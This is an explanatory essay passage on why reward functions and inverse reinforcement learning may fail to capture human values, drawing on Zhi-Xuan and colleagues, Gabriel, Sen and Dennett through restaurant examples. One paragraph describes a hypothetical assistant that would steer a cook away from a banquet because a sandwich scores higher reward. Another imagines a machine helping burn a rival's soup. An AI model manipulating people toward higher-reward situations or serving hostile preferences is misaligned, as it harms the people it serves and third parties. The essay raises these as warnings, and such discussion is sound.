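A reward function also ranks every pair of options, so either one has the higher total or the two are exactly equal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's values don't always allow this. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. The paper calls this a "preferential gap" and cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

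A gap differs from a tie in how people respond to small improvements. A cook can spend quiet evenings either helping an apprentice practise or sitting with a lonely regular customer, and does each half the time. Now suppose the practice also gets tomorrow's onions chopped. The cook picks practice with this bonus over practice without it 73 times in 100, so at β = 1 the bonus adds 1 to the reward. If practice and company were equally rewarding before, the cook should also choose practice with the bonus over company 73 times in 100. If the cook still chooses each half the time, no reward function with β = 1 fits all three choice rates.

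The observer could keep the reward function by supposing that the cook compares unlike things much less reliably. With β at 0.1 for those comparisons, the model predicts practice about 52 times in 100, and it would take roughly 1,500 evenings to tell that from an even split. But an assistant should treat the two explanations differently. If the cook is only bad at comparing the options, the assistant can help by working out which one is better. If there is a gap, then in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, a good assistant explains the options, leaves the choice to the cook and doesn't pretend to know the answer.

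Some decision theorists reply that a rational person has to close such gaps, because a trader could exploit anyone who didn't. A cook might swap the improved practice session for an evening with the customer, having no preference between them, and then swap the evening for the ordinary practice session, losing the bonus for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can avoid this by refusing any offer that is worse than something they have already turned down. The cook would have to remember earlier offers but not rank every option.

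They don't reject reward functions altogether. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single number may represent their preferences well enough. The drivers who weighed fuel against time were making this kind of choice. The objection applies more to serious moral or practical dilemmas.

For those, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates each option separately by each value, compares the values as far as they can in that context, and then decides. The second step may leave some options unranked. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method also scores each value separately, but its weighted sum always produces a complete ranking. In the case of the soup that has stood out too long, the three-step model allows for a cook who clearly sees both the risk to customers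 and the waste but has no view on which matters more.

"Helpful" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes an action and evaluates it. To judge whether passing an onion is helpful, a person has to work out what the colleague is trying to do and whether an onion would advance it. For example, a colleague holding a pan in each hand doesn't need an onion. A weight on "onion passed" therefore doesn't capture helpfulness, however accurate the weight is. This is a problem with simple features more than with IRL itself, since the altruism model already calculates the benefit of an onion from the colleague's own inferred reward.

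What someone treats as a good reason can also depend on their role. A head chef who tells a cook on duty that the sauce is too salty might keep quiet about the same sauce at that cook's birthday dinner. An observer could add the role to the state and fit a separate reward for each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a machine that added up its rewards across all contexts would have an incentive to choose the context with the higher reward. If an assistant received a reward of 10 for helping with a sandwich and 4 for helping with a banquet, it would gain by talking the cook out of the banquet. They propose that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which include more than learning what each person prefers.

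### Six things an assistant could follow

Even a perfect record of someone's preferences doesn't determine what a machine should do with them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six targets an AI system could aim at. Suppose a cook who has worked twelve days without a break tells a scheduling assistant, "Put me down for every shift next week."

| Target | What the assistant might do |
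|---|---|
| Instructions | Book every shift, including two that overlap |
| Expressed intentions | Book every shift that the cook can actually work |
| Revealed preferences | Book the kinds of shift that the cook has always taken |
| Informed preferences | Leave out the shifts that the cook would refuse on learning that they pay no overtime |
| Interests or well-being | Suggest some rest, for the sake of the cook's health |
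| Values | Leave free a shift that the cook promised to a colleague |

In its basic form, IRL is designed to infer revealed preferences. Informed preferences are what the cook would want if rational and fully informed. Gabriel points out that finding them means correcting the preferences people show, which takes more than observation. Even a fully informed person can want to hurt themselves or someone else.

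A person's interests are closer to something researchers can study, since there is fairly wide agreement that health, security and relationships make a life go better. But something can be in a person's interest without being right, as in Gabriel's example of theft, which may benefit the thief. The last target is therefore what the machine morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

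Revealed preferences can also be hostile to other people. An observer may correctly infer that a cook has an altruism level of −1 and wants a rival's soup to burn. A machine that served this preference would help burn the soup. Gabriel adds that people have preferences about how others conduct their private lives, and a machine that simply counted those preferences could restrict other people's freedom.

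### Failing to live up to a value

People often act against values they hold. Suppose a head chef believes it is wrong to shout at apprentices but still does so on eight busy evenings out of ten. The observer makes the same predictions for busy evenings whether the chef likes shouting or regrets every outburst. Gabriel lists addiction and severe hyperbolic discounting among the reasons people's choices can harm them. Losing one's temper is a more ordinary failure of the same general kind.

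The chef's other choices may be more informative. Someone who regretted the shouting might apologise after an outburst, and might use a calm morning to ask another cook to supervise the apprentice whenever orders pile up. Someone who liked shouting would have no reason to do either. IRL can use such choices if the observer includes calm mornings in the record and treats the lost temper as a lapse. Sen suggested representing the conflict itself by letting people rank different rankings of preferences. On busy evenings the chef acts on one ranking, but would prefer to act on another in which shouting comes last.

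A chef who condemns shouting but never takes even an easy step to prevent it is a harder case. Even if we could predict perfectly that this will continue, we could not tell from that whether the chef holds the value very weakly or has only learned to say the right thing.

Deprivation can distort preferences in a way that is harder to see, because the person may have no regrets. Gabriel cites Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to hardship more easily than others. For example, a dishwasher who has never had a job with proper breaks might never ask for breaks. A reward function that gives breaks no weight could predict this dishwasher's requests perfectly, but it would be a poor guide to what the dishwasher needs, or would ask for if they thought they were entitled to it.

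An experimenter could give the dishwasher regular breaks for a month and then offer the old schedule again. If the dishwasher refused, they might have learned what they had wanted all along, or they might have acquired a new preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when someone's preferences change by adapting to their surroundings rather than through learning, the later ones are in no sense more rational. To choose between the dishwasher's preferences before and after the month, somebody has to judge which conditions are fair for forming them.

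### Giving an account

Arnold and colleagues start from how people hold each other responsible. They argue that to judge an action, we need to know the person's intention and reasons, which norms applied, and what the person would have done in other circumstances. Their example is someone who opens a fire hydrant. The immediate reason is to get water out, and the further reasons may be to put out a fire and keep people safe. In a severe drought, the same action may conflict with emergency limits on water use.

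A good reward function can provide some of this. It predicts that the person would leave the hydrant shut if nothing were burning, and would use a bucket if that were enough. It can also help separate the person's aim, putting out the fire, from a side effect they would gladly have avoided, flooding the street. This is an advantage over copying behaviour, and Arnold and colleagues give IRL too little credit for it.

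An inferred reward function does less well when somebody disputes the person's reasons. Suppose a neighbour argues that the hospital needs the water more than an empty house does. If the person hadn't known about the hospital, the model can treat the argument as new information and predict a change of action. But the person may have known all along and now accept that they were giving the house too much weight. An ordinary reward function has fixed weights, so the observer would have to add a model of how arguments change them. Even if that model predicted the change perfectly, it might not distinguish a person who was persuaded from one who gave in to pressure. People care about the difference when they decide whether to trust someone next time.

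Arnold and colleagues therefore want machines to represent moral and legal principles explicitly, so that people can question and correct a decision while it is happening. This demand makes sense for machines that act among people, but it is too strict as a test of whether a person has a value, because people act on values they can't put into words and sometimes give false reasons for what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychological theories deny that reasons usually cause our actions. They reply that reasons can still justify actions, which may be what matters for a machine deciding how to act on someone's behalf.

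### Could a value just be the best explanation?

Most of these objections assume that having a value involves more than a pattern in what someone does. The strongest reply comes from interpretivist philosophers, who deny this. Dennett argues that if treating something as having beliefs and desires (the intentional stance) reliably predicts its behaviour over a wide range of situations, then it really does have them. This extends naturally to values. A cook values fairness if that is the best explanation of the cook's behaviour across enough situations, and there is no further fact about the cook for an observer to discover.

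One worry is that this makes values depend on the observer. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone and so had no need to mention beliefs. He argued that they would still miss something objective, namely the patterns that people see when they explain each other's actions. But Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his less reassuring sketch of an emerging interpretivist consensus, on which beliefs don't strictly speaking exist, though talk of them is "practically indispensable". If values had only that status, "the cook values fairness" would be only a useful way to talk about the pattern.

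The planner-and-reward theorem leaves open the possibility that a cook hates everything they reliably bring about. An interpretivist can answer that attributing values to someone just is finding the explanation that makes reasonable sense of them, so the perverse explanation was never a serious candidate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly recommend modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and thought. They say this approach is also morally appealing because it treats people as rational creatures who make mistakes, rather than as mechanisms to describe in the fewest possible words.

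More than one sensible explanation of the cook's behaviour may remain, and interpretivists disagree about what follows. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) reports that Dennett thought its writer differed from him mainly in believing that we can always attribute mental content in a highly determinate way. If we can, enough evidence should single out one account of the cook's values. On Dennett's view, two accounts might fit everything the cook would ever do, and then there would be no fact about which was correct.

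This reply supports the idea of inferring values more than any particular reward function. The pattern that makes up a value includes much more than passing onions. Someone who values fairness usually objects when others are treated unfairly, feels bad about taking too much, and thinks that other people have the same reason to share. An interpretivist would expect the best explanation to cover all of that. It would also have to be better than simpler explanations, because the search for rules described earlier found rules even in simulated agents that had none. A weight fitted only to onion passes would fall well short of this standard, even if it predicted every pass.

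### What perfect prediction would leave open

In practice, the two sides would accept much of the same evidence. Suppose the cook shares when nobody can find out, admits to having taken too large a portion, and objects to an unfair rota that benefits them. Suppose they also give fairness as their reason and change their mind when shown that a plan is unfair. An interpretivist would count all this as part of the pattern. Sen, who wanted information beyond people's choices, could also accept the cook's statements and regrets. If the cook objected only to rotas that gave them extra work, both sides would doubt that the cook valued fairness.

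Strict interpretivists and people who think that a value is an inner state would still disagree about two cooks who would act and speak identically in every possible situation. The first cook weighs up what is fair each time. The second has memorised an impossibly long list of what a fair person would do and say, and follows it without caring about fairness. A strict interpretivist would have to say that both value fairness, while someone who thinks that a value is an inner state would say that only the first does. A brain scan might reveal that the cooks decide by different processes, but the interpretivist could accept the scan and deny that it matters. Observing more of the cooks' behaviour could not settle the disagreement, because they are assumed to behave identically.

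Even if everyone agreed on what it means to have a value, they could still disagree about whether people's values are right. Suppose the cooks in one restaurant keep all the tips and leave none for the dishwashers. An observer could predict this perfectly, and could learn from the cooks' arguments that they sincerely think it is right because they trained for longer. In another restaurant, the cooks might keep the tips but admit that they ought to share them. An observer who listened as well as watched could tell the two restaurants apart, but wouldn't learn from this whether the cooks in either one are entitled to the money.

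Gabriel frames this as the distinction between facts and values. We can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. This problem is separate from that of choosing the assumptions an observer needs to infer what someone wants. Those assumptions help establish that the cooks value their training above an equal split. Whether an assistant should divide the tips that way is a moral question about that value.

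More data about the same people may not help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most people who label harmful content are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system that learns from their labels will almost certainly cause harm. Researchers also make moral judgements before they collect any data. Gabriel asks whether a machine should learn from everyone or exclude people whose conduct is plainly unethical, and who would decide whom to exclude.

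It is possible to know exactly what a person values without approving of it, so someone who only wants to detect values can leave these questions to others, but anyone who builds a machine to act on those values has to address them. Gabriel thinks the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to identify the one true moral theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate the standards for its role. In the restaurant, that would give the dishwashers a say in how the assistant divides the tips, no matter how accurately it had learned the cooks' rule.
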